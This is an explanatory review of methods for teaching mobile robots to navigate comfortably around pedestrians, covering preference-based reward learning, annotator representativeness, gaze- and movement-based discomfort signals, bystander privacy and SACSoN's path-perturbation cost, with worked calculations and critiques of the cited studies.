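FAPL trains the robot in simulation:

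1. The researchers steer the simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard, to provide examples of sensible driving.
2. The robot explores for 3,000 practice runs. It earns points for reaching situations unlike those it has already met, which gives the raters a wide range of behaviour to judge.
3. A rater compares two recorded segments of about 15 seconds each and picks the better one or calls them equal. The reward function, a small neural network, adjusts to fit the answers.
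4. The policy trains on the learned reward. Each time the reward function changes, the program rescores all the stored recordings so that the policy does not learn from outdated scores.

The last two steps repeat. Raters judge the researchers' demonstrations along with everything else, so a clumsy demonstration can lose.

To connect rewards to choices, FAPL uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952. If the two segments have total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, then

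probability of choosing the first = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If the rewards for two segments are 1.2 and 0.4, their exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, which add up to 4.81. Since 3.32 / 4.81 is 0.69, the model predicts that raters will choose the first segment about 69 per cent of the time. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

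Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks the first segment and 1.17 if the rater picks the second, in which case training corrects the network more.

The formula uses only differences, so no level of the learned reward means "acceptable". A rater who picks the less frightening of two frightening passes provides the same kind of data as one who picks the better of two pleasant ones.

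Each answer takes a rater's time, so FAPL selects the pairs whose outcome is least certain under the current reward function. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when the predicted odds are even, 0.89 bits when one segment has a 69 per cent chance of being preferred and 0.29 bits when that chance is 95 per cent. The drawback is that the odds may be even because the network has not yet learned the difference between the segments, or because the segments are about equally good, in which case the answer adds little information.

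Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, made 1,500 comparisons for FAPL and another 1,500 for APL, a simpler version without the demonstrations or the exploration stage.

### Results in simulation and with a real robot

Wang and colleagues compared both versions with three earlier learning methods, CADRL, SARL and RGL, which they trained on the handwritten reward. They tested each method on 500 new scenarios at each crowd size. "Discomfort frequency" is the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 m of a pedestrian.

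| Method | Travel time, 5 people | Travel time, 15 people | Discomfort frequency, 5 people | Discomfort frequency, 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 29.4 s | 41.3 s | 20.3% | 43.5% |
| SARL | 27.3 s | 38.7 s | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| RGL | 22.9 s | 32.7 s | 28.8% | 47.4% |
| APL | 24.2 s | 31.9 s | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| FAPL | 25.3 s | 34.1 s | 1.8% | 4.8% |

FAPL spent the least time close to people and was only slightly slower than the fastest methods. Most of the improvement came from the comparisons, since APL had almost the same advantage without the demonstrations.

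The test also favoured the preference-based methods. The discomfort measure starts at 0.3 m, but the handwritten reward penalises closeness only below 0.2 m, so the older methods were not penalised for coming between 0.2 and 0.3 m from a pedestrian. Because the pedestrians are simulated, "discomfort" here measures only distance.

The simulated pedestrians avoided one another but ignored the robot. Wang and colleagues chose this setting so that the robot could not learn to make everyone give way. It also meant raters never saw a pedestrian react to the robot.

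The researchers then tested FAPL, APL and SARL on a real robot with ten volunteers (average age 21.9). The volunteers were split into two groups and walked between assigned points in an open space while the robot crossed it. Each group experienced each method in three scenarios, without knowing which one was controlling the robot, and rated the robot from 1 to 5 for comfort and naturalness.

Volunteers who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL highest on both scales. Those who had kept further away reported little difference in comfort between the three methods. Wang and colleagues published the ratings as a chart, without averages or significance tests in the text, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The robot's driving also affected who came within 0.6 m, so the close volunteers may not be comparable across methods.

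The volunteers' comments help to explain the ratings. One liked that FAPL "turned right to give me enough space" early on. Another said that SARL's sudden stops made them "a little nervous and annoyed". Some of those stops may have come from a rule that protected the hardware by halting the robot whenever it tried to turn more than 90 degrees. This rule would have made a method that often chose sharp turns look worse.

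### More comparisons, or no people at all

In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) increased the number of comparisons to 1.13 million, using 187,920 scenes from SCAND, a dataset of remote-controlled robots driving around a university campus. For each scene, they drew four possible paths on the robot's camera image: the path it had taken, two rotated copies, and one that took account of which side an annotator thought the robot should favour. Two of eight annotators judged each scene, picking the "safer or more appropriate" path in each pair, and they agreed 79.3 per cent of the time.

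The resulting reward function correctly predicted 83 per cent of choices in recordings held back for testing. The researchers used it to retrain three existing policies, which they tested on a four-legged robot among obstacles and approaching pedestrians. On average, the retrained policies got the robot to its goal in 56 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for policies trained to copy the recorded paths. Collisions and safety interventions fell from about 0.96 to 0.21 per run. These are large gains in objective safety, but the tests did not include comfort ratings from the pedestrians.

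Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replaced annotators with fixed rules, arguing that human subjectivity biases the reward. The rules rank a segment without a collision above one with a collision. Otherwise, they favour the segment that makes more progress towards the goal. Time spent dangerously close to a pedestrian changes the strength of the preference but never reverses it. If neither robot collides, one that passes dangerously close to someone therefore ranks above one that keeps its distance, even if it gains only a few centimetres.

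With one training algorithm, robots trained using SPLC reached their goal in 94.6 per cent of simulated tests, compared with 93.2 per cent for robots trained using a reward learned from human labels. With another algorithm, the figures were 90.6 and 62.2 per cent. But the tests measured success, collisions and time, which are close to what the rules reward, so the results cannot establish that people would prefer how the SPLC robots behave. If annotators disagree because people want different things, removing their subjectivity also removes information about what people want.

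Other researchers have changed what they ask people. *HALO* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions about the robot's camera view, such as whether it can turn left. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses people's reasons for their judgements, which could help distinguish "too close" from "too slow". In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a user tells the robot in ordinary language how to adjust its behaviour. This is convenient for the user but gives bystanders no way to express their own preferences.

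### Can an annotator stand in for the person being passed?

The people who made the comparisons for FAPL and CHOP were annotators, judging encounters that they were not part of. The case for using them has three premises:

1. A recording shows what makes a pass comfortable or uncomfortable.
2. An annotator asked for the better behaviour picks the one that the person being passed would prefer.
3. Annotators' preferences match those of the people the robot will meet.

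If all three are true, a robot trained on annotators' choices should behave roughly as passers-by would like.

The premise about recordings is doubtful because annotators often watch from above. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people the same robot paths from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 m, and from that of a pedestrian 2.53 m away. Participants found the robot significantly more disturbing from the nearest position than from overhead, but their ratings of its sociability (how warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly it seemed) did not differ significantly between those two views.

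Viewpoint can change the differences annotators see between behaviours. This is a bigger problem than if every pass looked milder from above, because then annotators could still rank passes correctly, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the ranking and its strength. In one condition, the robot slowed down and nodded at the participant. The nod raised average sociability from 3.50 to 4.48 out of 7 when seen from the nearest position, but left it unchanged at 3.99 when seen from overhead. Training a robot on overhead comparisons would therefore not have taught it to nod.

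De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, collected 2,325 comparisons in virtual reality and on flat screens. They found that the display affected both how consistently people chose and the resulting policies. CHOP uses footage from the robot's own camera, which has a different weakness because annotators see the robot's whole approach when it overtakes a pedestrian who can't see it coming.

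An annotator also runs no risk and sees only what the robot did, while a pedestrian has to worry about what it might do next. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) models part of this problem by simulating 50 possible outcomes of each robot action. Its simulated teachers can weigh those outcomes using prospect theory, a model of how people treat risky choices. Because the teachers are formulas, this work cannot show how much real annotators underestimate a pedestrian's worry.

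Whether annotators choose on the pedestrian's behalf depends on what they are asked. CHOP's annotators considered nearby people, but also obstacles and progress towards the goal, so they could reasonably favour a quick pass that the pedestrian would have liked less.

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, showed people videos of robots filmed from above, described each robot's task, and asked them to score the robot's behaviour. They trained a network on the scores, and its estimates for new videos had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. When the task was to find a fire extinguisher, the network scored very slow robots close to zero and penalised close passes less. This is sensible for judging the whole situation, but a bystander who doesn't know about the fire may still find a close pass uncomfortable.

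The weakest assumption is that annotators resemble the people the robot will meet. FAPL's raters all worked in or studied robotics, and the Stockholm corridor trial gave tentative evidence that people with technical backgrounds may accept closer passes. A tall, agile annotator may see no problem with a robot that passes level with a wheelchair user's face, or that makes someone who walks with a stick take a quick step.

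Culture may matter too, as the difference between German and Japanese ratings of the cleaning robot suggests. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), participants at one of two research sites reported significantly more discomfort, but the sites also used different robots, so the cause is unclear. *ACME* (2026), a navigation dataset that covers several cultures and types of robot, may help separate the effects of culture and robot type.

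Recruiting more varied annotators helps only if the method preserves the differences between them. Suppose 69 per cent of annotators choose a wide pass over a quick one. Everyone might slightly prefer the wide pass, or 31 per cent might strongly want the robot to hurry up. A single Bradley-Terry reward is the same in both cases, so the robot will pass widely in both.

Quality checks can also remove unusual preferences. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept 22 of their 49 raters. They excluded most of the others for skipping control questions or contradicting themselves, but six for deviating too far from the average opinion. Some of those six may have been careless, and others may have had different needs.

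The usual reply is that researchers have no practical alternative, because a robot cannot stop and question every bystander. A passer-by also experiences only one version of an encounter, so they cannot compare it with another. Nobody should have to stand in front of a badly trained robot so that researchers can collect examples of bad driving.

This is a good reason to use annotators for most of the training data, but it does not show that their choices are accurate. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave questionnaires to pedestrians who had met a cleaning robot at a train station. A few hundred answers from bystanders would be too few to train a policy from scratch, but they could show whether annotators' choices predict how bystanders feel.

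Virtual reality is a compromise because it puts the rater inside the encounter, although the robot still cannot hurt them. *RLSLM* (2025) used it to collect comfort ratings for three navigation methods. For the dataset behind *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), the simulation paused at random so that a person following a robot could rate it.

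### Copying drivers and asking vision-language models

People can also demonstrate good behaviours instead of comparing examples. Panigrahi, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Learning Social Robot Navigation with Multimodal Perception*, trained networks to reproduce the paths and joystick commands in SCAND. Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024), in *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation*, favour learning from demonstrations because researchers do not agree on what makes navigation "social", so any handwritten reward is incomplete. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, infers a reward from demonstrations, but Yildirim and colleagues object that it usually requires researchers to choose the relevant features first, which brings the researchers' assumptions back in.

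Unlike an annotator looking at a still image, a driver can respond to pedestrians as they react. But a demonstration shows only one path, not whether another would have been better. Seneviratne and colleagues add that recorded paths contain joystick noise and delays. Datasets can also rely on very few drivers, as in SCAND, where four people did all 8.7 hours of driving.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could judge scenes more cheaply than people. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' answers with people's on 4,968 questions about SCAND scenes, such as whether a pedestrian was in the robot's way. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched a human answer 62 per cent of the time. One person's answer matched another's 60 per cent of the time, and a set of handwritten rules based on pedestrians' positions reached 64 per cent. Always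 giving the most common human answer would have scored 74 per cent. Much stronger models have appeared since, but people disagree so often that no single answer can match everyone's.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) asked 54 people to choose among three or four paths drawn on each image. In most scenes, the path most people chose was among a vision-language model's top two choices. This is a lenient test, because two random picks would include the most popular path between half and two thirds of the time. The participants chose the path they would walk themselves, which may differ from how they would like a robot to pass them.

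A model can also judge an encounter well in general and still misjudge comfort. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five language models transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot. The models' estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, which the researchers measured by asking whether the conversation had felt strange, the correlations were negative for every model, from −0.44 to −0.67. The models seem to have taken lively participation as a sign of ease. These were conversations, so the result may not apply to passing a robot in a corridor. Lockwood and colleagues recommend adding bodily evidence, such as gaze, distance and physiological signals.

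## Reading discomfort from body movement and gaze

A robot could learn from the bodily reactions of the people it meets, instead of from annotators watching recordings. If someone leans back or looks away when the robot comes close, the robot could leave more room next time. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* with a humanoid robot that adapted to each person during an interaction without asking questions.

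### Six settings and one score

The robot could change six settings. Three were its distances from the person during intimate, personal and social interactions. The other three were how much of the time it met the person's gaze, how long it waited before gesturing, and how fast it gestured.

To score a combination of settings, the system measured how far the person moved and how much of the time they looked at the robot:

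reward = 500 × (share of time spent looking at the robot) − 0.2 × (movement in millimetres).

A person who moved 500 mm and looked at the robot 60 per cent of the time would score 300 points for gaze minus 100 for movement, or 200. The maximum is 500, for someone who stands still and never looks away. Moving 25 mm lowers the score as much as looking at the robot for one percentage point less of the time. The formula is based on the assumption that uncomfortable people shift about, back away or look elsewhere.

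The robot used policy-gradient reinforcement learning to raise the score. This method tries small changes to a policy and then moves it in the direction that scored better. Before each update, the robot tried ten variations, each of which randomly raised, lowered or kept each of the six settings. For each setting, it then compared the average scores of the three options. For example, if variations with a larger personal distance averaged 260 points, those with the same distance averaged 200, and those with a smaller distance averaged 150, the robot would increase the distance.

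Ten variations are few for six settings, because each setting is raised in only about three of them, lowered in about three and left unchanged in the rest. All six settings also vary at once, so when a person steps back from a fast gesture, the distance the robot was using at the time gets a lower score too.

Mitsunaga and colleagues compared the learned settings with what 12 people said they wanted. They excluded three other people, and the last column of the table shows the results with those three counted as failures.

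| Setting | People it suited, out of 12 | Share of 12 | Share of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three distances | 8, 7 and 10 | 67%, 58% and 83% | 53%, 47% and 67% |
| Meeting the person's gaze | 7 | 58% | 47% |
| Waiting time | 6 | 50% | 40% |
| Gesture speed | 5 | 42% | 33% |

A distance counted as suitable if it fell within the range the person found acceptable. Other settings counted as suitable if they were close to the person's stated preference. The results appear best for distance, but a wide acceptable range makes a distance more likely to count as suitable. The change from the first settings to the last was not statistically significant. Some settings may have suited people from the start, and a robot that never adapted might have done nearly as well.

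One participant's reactions help explain why speed did worst. This person stared at the robot more when it moved too fast, and staring was scored as approval. If someone looks at the robot 80 per cent of the time instead of 60 because they are alarmed, the robot gains 100 points, the same as if they had moved half a metre less, so training would favour the speed that alarmed them.

### People who gave no sign

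The three people whom Mitsunaga and colleagues excluded showed the experimenter that they were uncomfortable, but they neither moved nor looked away, so the reward function rated their interactions as close to perfect.

The robot had no way to improve for people who stood still and kept looking. Such a person produces about 500 points at every distance and speed, so all ten variations score nearly the same. The usual form of the method makes this worse by giving every update the same overall size. A difference of a point or two, perhaps because the person shifted their weight, would change the settings as much as a strong reaction.

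Leaving these people out is reasonable when testing whether the method works for people who react. But anyone deciding whether to use such a robot around the public needs to count them, because one person in five gave the method nothing to learn from. With only 15 people in the study, the true proportion could be much smaller or larger.

The three may have stood still out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it. In public, some people cannot step back, such as a wheelchair user in a narrow corridor or someone in the middle of a queue. A dense crowd can also restrict movement, judging by the recordings of robots among pedestrians.

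Discomfort may not show on people's faces either. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, recorded 54 people by webcam as they watched 46 short videos, most of which showed a person or a robot failing at something. Some viewers never reacted. *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots* (2024), an experiment on a university campus, sorted pedestrians' reactions to a robot into smiles, visible discomfort and "neutral", which covered every other expression. An uneasy pedestrian who kept a straight face would be classed as "neutral", along with pedestrians who did not care.

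How much a robot can learn from a lack of reaction depends on how often uncomfortable people react. Suppose half of passers-by are uncomfortable, and 10 per cent of the comfortable ones react for other reasons. If 80 per cent of uncomfortable people react, someone who shows no reaction has an 18 per cent chance of being uncomfortable. If only 40 per cent react, the chance is 40 per cent, so the robot has learned little beyond the 50 per cent it started with. To estimate these rates, researchers have to ask people how they felt, including those who showed no reaction.

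### From a conversation partner to a passer-by

The people in this experiment were interacting with the robot, so the two measurements do not mean the same thing for people passing a robot in a corridor. People normally face whoever they are talking to, so looking away may be a sign of unease. But a pedestrian who ignores a passing robot may be perfectly comfortable, and one who watches it closely may be checking that it will not hit them. The gaze term might therefore need the opposite sign for bystanders.

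The movement term fails more obviously. The robot would lose 280 points per second if a pedestrian simply walked at 1.4 m/s, and even constant gaze could offset only 500 points in total. A version for pedestrians would have to count only the part of their movement that the robot caused, which requires estimating where they would have walked without it.

A bystander may also be near the robot for only a few seconds and never meet it again, which is too little time to try the ten variations needed for one update. The robot could instead pool reactions, trying each variation on many passers-by and learning one average setting for a particular corridor. That setting would suit the people who flinch, because people who show no reaction would produce about the same reward whatever the robot did and so would have almost no influence on the result.

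The method's main comparison may still be useful. A single glance is ambiguous, but if people glance at a robot twice as often when it passes at 50 cm as when it passes at a metre, the distance is probably the cause. A designer would need to ask some of them whether they glanced more out of worry or curiosity.

### Predicting what a follower thinks of a robot

Later researchers have inferred what a glance or a step means by training models on people's stated opinions. For *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023), Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues had 60 people wear virtual reality headsets and follow a robot through a simulated warehouse. The robot sometimes drove efficiently to its destination, sometimes spun on the spot for 20 seconds and sometimes set off in the wrong direction. During pauses, participants rated how competent and surprising the robot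 was, and how clear its intentions were, on a scale from 1 to 5. This produced almost 3,000 ratings, each paired with the preceding eight seconds of behaviour.

To find out how hard the task was for people, the researchers paid 100 annotators to guess 120 of the ratings. Some saw only an animated copy of the participant's face. Others saw only a plan of the scene showing the robot, its goal, nearby people and obstacles, and the direction of the participant's gaze. The rest saw both. The table compares their guesses about competence with those of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and with ratings drawn at random in the same proportions as the training data.

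| Who or what guessed | Accuracy: face | Accuracy: plan | Accuracy: both | F1: face | F1: plan | F1: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 21% | 21% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Human annotators | 19% | 40% | 42% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | 33% | 52% | 52% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Annotators who saw only a face did no better than chance. The animation may have lost subtle expressions, but the random forest, which used the headset's measurements directly, also had an F1 score close to chance. Adding the face to the plan hardly helped the annotators or the random forest. Faces were more useful for judging whether the robot's intentions had seemed clear. On that question, the random forest's F1 score was 0.28 with either the face or the plan alone, compared with about 0.2 for random draws.

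Guessing became easier when Zhang and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, low and medium-to-high. The annotators' F1 scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.69. The models averaged 0.62 on people whose data was not used in training.

The researchers then took a real robot to two indoor spaces at Yale University and asked passing pedestrians to follow it. Forty-five agreed and gave 235 ratings, though agreeing to follow the robot meant they were no longer bystanders. The robot often had no clear view of their faces, so the researchers used only data on movement and surroundings. Models trained on data from these pedestrians had F1 scores of around 0.6 for the two-category ratings, and models trained on data from virtual reality scored between 0.55 and 0.58. The scores varied greatly from person to person, partly because each pedestrian gave only about five ratings.

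Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask people directly when it predicts a poor impression. If it asked only then, it would miss anyone whose discomfort it had failed to detect, so it would need to ask some people at random too. Repeated requests may also become less effective. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), a robot playing a video game with people reminded them to rate its play. People gave less feedback in the ten seconds after a reminder during the second game with reminders than during the first.

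### How much does watching the person add?

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model of the same warehouse data. It predicts whether a follower would give the robot a high rating (4 or 5) using only the robot's movement and rotation relative to its goal, with no observations of the follower. On people it had not been trained on, the model's F1 scores were 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intentions, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 for a random forest that also used faces.

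These scores are better than a model would get by always giving the same answer. The published averages imply that roughly 40 per cent of the competence ratings were high. Always predicting "high" would therefore give an F1 score of about 0.57. Always predicting "low" would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 83.5 per cent for the model.

More elaborate models have added little. *STARS* (Tsoi, Munje and colleagues, 2026) represented the robot and the people around it as a network of moving points and reached F1 scores of about 0.80 for competence, 0.74 for surprise and 0.73 for clear intentions. An ordinary neural network trained on the same data scored 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70.

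A robot should still take people's reactions into account. The warehouse robot made obvious mistakes, and its distance from the goal was enough to reveal most of them. A delivery robot that brushes past someone's elbow on a direct route to its destination would score well on the same measurements. The followers also rated competence, surprise and clarity, but not their own comfort.

Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, reused a simplified version of the model on a real robot patrolling corridors. Its judgements agreed closely with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, 0.88 corresponds to 94 per cent. But the labels described how competent the robot seemed from an operator's perspective, and the researchers had removed the human variables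 because their tests did not involve interaction with people. Although the measure was originally based on the opinions of people following a robot, high scores in this version went with efficient paths and few unnecessary turns.

*Bi3* (2026), a dataset of people and robots moving together, provides evidence against judging people's impressions of a robot from its motion alone. Three of its navigation methods differed only subtly on standard motion measurements, but people formed very different impressions of them. Impressions also varied strongly from one trial to the next.

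### Faces, pupils and people the model already knows

Some published results for faces look much better than those from the warehouse. Bremers and colleagues used the webcam recordings to train a network that labelled single video frames as "reaction" or "neutral", with F1 scores of 90 to 95 per cent depending on how they had labelled the training data. For the highest score, researchers had also marked by eye when each person reacted. However, the network had seen other frames of the same people in training, so the scores don't measure how well it would work on strangers. They also don't measure whether it could detect discomfort in people who showed no visible reaction, because it had learned to recognise only visible ones.

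Models trained on a person's face have an advantage with that person because people react so differently from one another. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which no two participants reacted in the same way to the same robot error. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) detected robot errors with a camera worn around the bystander's neck and pointed at the chin. Their model generalised especially well to new data from people already in its training set. A robot usually has no earlier data on a passer-by, who will not be wearing its camera either.

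Even with cooperative volunteers, researchers lose many recordings. Bremers and colleagues excluded 55 of 109 recruits because they watched too few videos or because of problems with the picture, the lighting or the person's position. Candon excluded 166 of 360 people from another webcam experiment, for reasons including poor internet connections and too little usable footage. In the street, people also turn away, wear masks or hold up phones. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), about a robot in a church, describes visitors who would talk to the robot only while filming it, which hid their faces from its camera.

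Eye-tracking glasses avoid most of these problems, but the results are no better. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people sat and chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 cm tall, for three minutes at each of four distances from 2 m to 0.5 m. Average comfort fell only from 8.32 to 7.64 out of 10. The researchers split the ratings into comfortable and not comfortable, and their best model, a decision tree, predicted the category with an F1 score of 0.73.

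Always guessing the same category would have worked about as well as the decision tree. The published figures imply that 49 of the 76 ratings belonged to the category used to calculate the F1 score. Guessing that category every time would be right 49 times, compared with 51 for the tree, and would have a higher F1 score (0.78).

The tree relied most on the smallest diameter of the person's pupils. Kushina and colleagues kept the lighting constant because pupils also respond to light, but nobody can control the lighting for a robot moving between a sunny pavement and a doorway. In an earlier experiment with the same distances but a human conversation partner, the best model was a transformer, with an F1 score of 0.87. With the robot, the transformer scored only 0.57. Signs of discomfort between people may therefore be a poor guide to discomfort near robots, although both experiments were small.

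### The privacy cost of watching people

A robot that adapts to bystanders' reactions has to observe people who never agreed to take part. Researchers who film robots in public already face this problem. For *Walking with Robots*, researchers recorded many hundreds of passers-by around an airport's cleaning robots. They kept their cameras visible, got permission from the airport authority and blurred faces in the published extracts, but judged it impractical to ask everyone for consent.

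For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of mobile rubbish bins, researchers asked for consent afterwards from people who had actively interacted with the robots, but not from those who had merely passed by. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that sometimes needed help, followed a similar rule. An ethics board can accept this for a short study with little risk. But a commercial robot might record the same residents every day, and again nobody would ask the least involved people for consent.

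Blurring also protects people only after they have been recorded. A robot that reads expressions needs an unblurred face, at least briefly, and could use the same image to identify the person. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) warns that cameras can record bystanders and let others infer sensitive attributes. It proposes a way for bystanders to signal their privacy preference to a device, which then protects their faces before it stores or transmits the video. But bystanders have to know about the camera and make the effort to signal. Someone standing close by can also change another person's preference, deliberately or by accident.

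The accuracy results make this trade-off easier. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reliable tracking of people's positions over detailed facial expressions, because positions were more useful in most of their tests and are easier to measure. A robot that keeps only positions loses little accuracy and collects less sensitive data. But positions are not anonymous, since a record of someone leaving the same front door at ten past eight every morning can identify them without a picture.

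Another difficulty with adapting to individuals is that the robot has to store something that identifies them. If it learns that one resident wants two metres of space, it can use this the next day only if it recognises that resident. It could avoid storing identifying information by learning a single distance for the whole corridor, but it would then start too close every time it met that resident.

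## Training a robot to leave people's paths undisturbed

To learn from a pedestrian's movements, a robot has to separate the movements it caused from those the person had planned anyway. *SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its training method on this separation. It uses the term "counterfactual perturbation" for how far a person's path departs from the one they would have taken had the robot not intruded. A woman walking to the printer, for example, should follow the same line at the same pace as if the robot had stood still. The method needs only her position over time, not her ratings or a view of her face.

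### Predicting two versions of the same walk

The woman walks to the printer only once, so nobody can observe both versions of her walk. Hirose and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict them. The network takes the recent positions of the person and the robot, along with the robot's next eight planned positions, and predicts the person's next eight positions. The training program runs the network once with the robot's actual plan and once with the plan replaced by zeros, which represent a robot that stops where it is to give way. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated perturbation.

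The network learned from HuRoN, a dataset that the researchers recorded with two robots in five office environments at a university. Over 24 days, the robots drove for 75 hours, covered 58.7 km and encountered people more than 4,000 times. Half of each training batch came from this dataset and half from simulated walks based on the social force model.

The robot needs the prediction network only during training. The finished policy converts camera images and a picture of the next place on its route into speed and turning commands, without detecting pedestrians as a separate step.

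The network predicts where people will walk without any information about walls, doors or other people, so someone about to turn into an office can look the same as someone going straight on. Its mean squared error on recorded walks was 0.0083. If that figure is in square metres, the predictions were typically off by about 9 cm.

That error was also measured only on walks that happened. Researchers cannot check a prediction of what the same person would have done if the robot had stopped. *SACSoN*'s simulated walks include robots that stop early to give way, so its predictions for a stopped robot may depend partly on how simulated people behave. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* had the same problem when it edited videos to show a robot behaving differently. The researchers could not predict how the people would respond, so they left those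 people's movements unchanged.

### What a sidestep costs

The perturbation cost is the average squared distance between the two predicted positions:

perturbation cost = (*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*₈²) / 8,

where *e*₁ is the distance in metres at the first step and *e*₈ the distance at the eighth.

Suppose the robot's plan makes someone drift steadily to one side, by 0.0375 m at the first step and 0.3 m at the eighth. The squares add up to 0.287, so the cost is 0.036. If the drift reached 0.6 m by the eighth step, the cost would be four times as high, at 0.143. Because the formula compares positions at the same moment, a person who gradually falls 0.3 m behind results in the same cost as one who drifts 0.3 m sideways.

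A separate personal-space cost applies when the robot comes too close. Hirose and colleagues allowed 0.45 m for the person, roughly Hall's intimate zone, and 0.25 m for the robot, so the cost starts when their centres are less than 0.7 m apart. If they come within 0.5 m, the cost is 0.2. (As printed, the formula uses the shallowest intrusion over the eight steps, but the paper's description of a similar term suggests that it should use the closest approach.)

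Training multiplies the perturbation cost by 10 and the personal-space cost by 100, so the 0.3 m drift adds 0.36 to the total, while the approach to 0.5 m adds 20. One centimetre of intrusion adds 1, nearly three times as much as the drift. Beyond 0.7 m the personal-space cost is zero, and the perturbation cost is the main term discouraging the robot from making people move aside. The total also includes terms for avoiding obstacles and making progress, because a robot that never moved would have no perturbation cost.

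### What the tests measured

Hirose and colleagues compared their policy with ExAug, their earlier navigation system, which has neither cost. Both policies learned from the half of HuRoN in which the robot steered towards people. They also trained a third policy, with both costs, on the half in which it did not. Each policy made 15 runs of 13 to 38 m.

| | ExAug, approach data | Both costs, ordinary data | Both costs, approach data |
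|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Collisions with objects | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Time inside personal space | 85 s | 85 s | 58 s |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 20 to one, which is a large gain in objective safety. It is weaker evidence that the robot left people's paths undisturbed, because the researchers did not measure how far people departed from their intended routes. They had also asked the pedestrians to walk around the robot, so that each policy would face similar encounters.

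The comparison with ExAug cannot isolate the effect of the perturbation cost either, because the researchers added both costs together. The personal-space cost directly penalises closeness, and a robot trained with that cost alone might have done just as well.

The same problem affects the ratings. Seventeen people, about 80 per cent of them students, each walked around the robot under all three policies without knowing which was running. They answered four questions about its social compliance and smoothness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the full method had the highest average on each. The robot was slow and built on a Roomba vacuum-cleaner base, so people might react differently to a delivery robot moving at walking pace.

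Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, isolated the effect of a perturbation penalty, though only in simulation. They trained one policy with the penalty and one without, then ran each test twice, once with the robot's effect on pedestrians switched on and once with it off. They compared the resulting paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk the whole of one path and a dog the whole of the other, without either turning back.

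The penalty reduced the average Fréchet distance by between 5 and 12 per cent in four scenarios. In a fifth, where pedestrians closed in on the robot from all sides, the distance rose from 4.43 to 4.72. The effects are small, and the test favoured the penalty because the same pedestrian model was used in both training and testing. The Fréchet distance also does not account for timing. If someone stops for ten seconds to let the robot pass and then continues along the same line, the distance is zero, whereas *SACSoN*'s cost would include the delay.

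### From undisturbed to comfortable

Hirose and colleagues propose undisturbed paths as one possible way to achieve "social compliance", which is a weaker claim than saying that undisturbed people are comfortable. A designer who uses undisturbed paths to make people comfortable has to assume that people change course if and only if they are uneasy, that a stationary robot would have bothered nobody, and that the nearest person represents everyone else.

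Uneasy people do not always change course. Some stood still near the adaptive humanoid robot, and in the Eindhoven trials, how far people moved away did not predict their comfort ratings. If frightened office workers tend to keep walking, the network will learn to predict straight paths for them, and the robot will receive almost no penalty for passing them at 0.8 m. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the network would only predict those straight paths more accurately.

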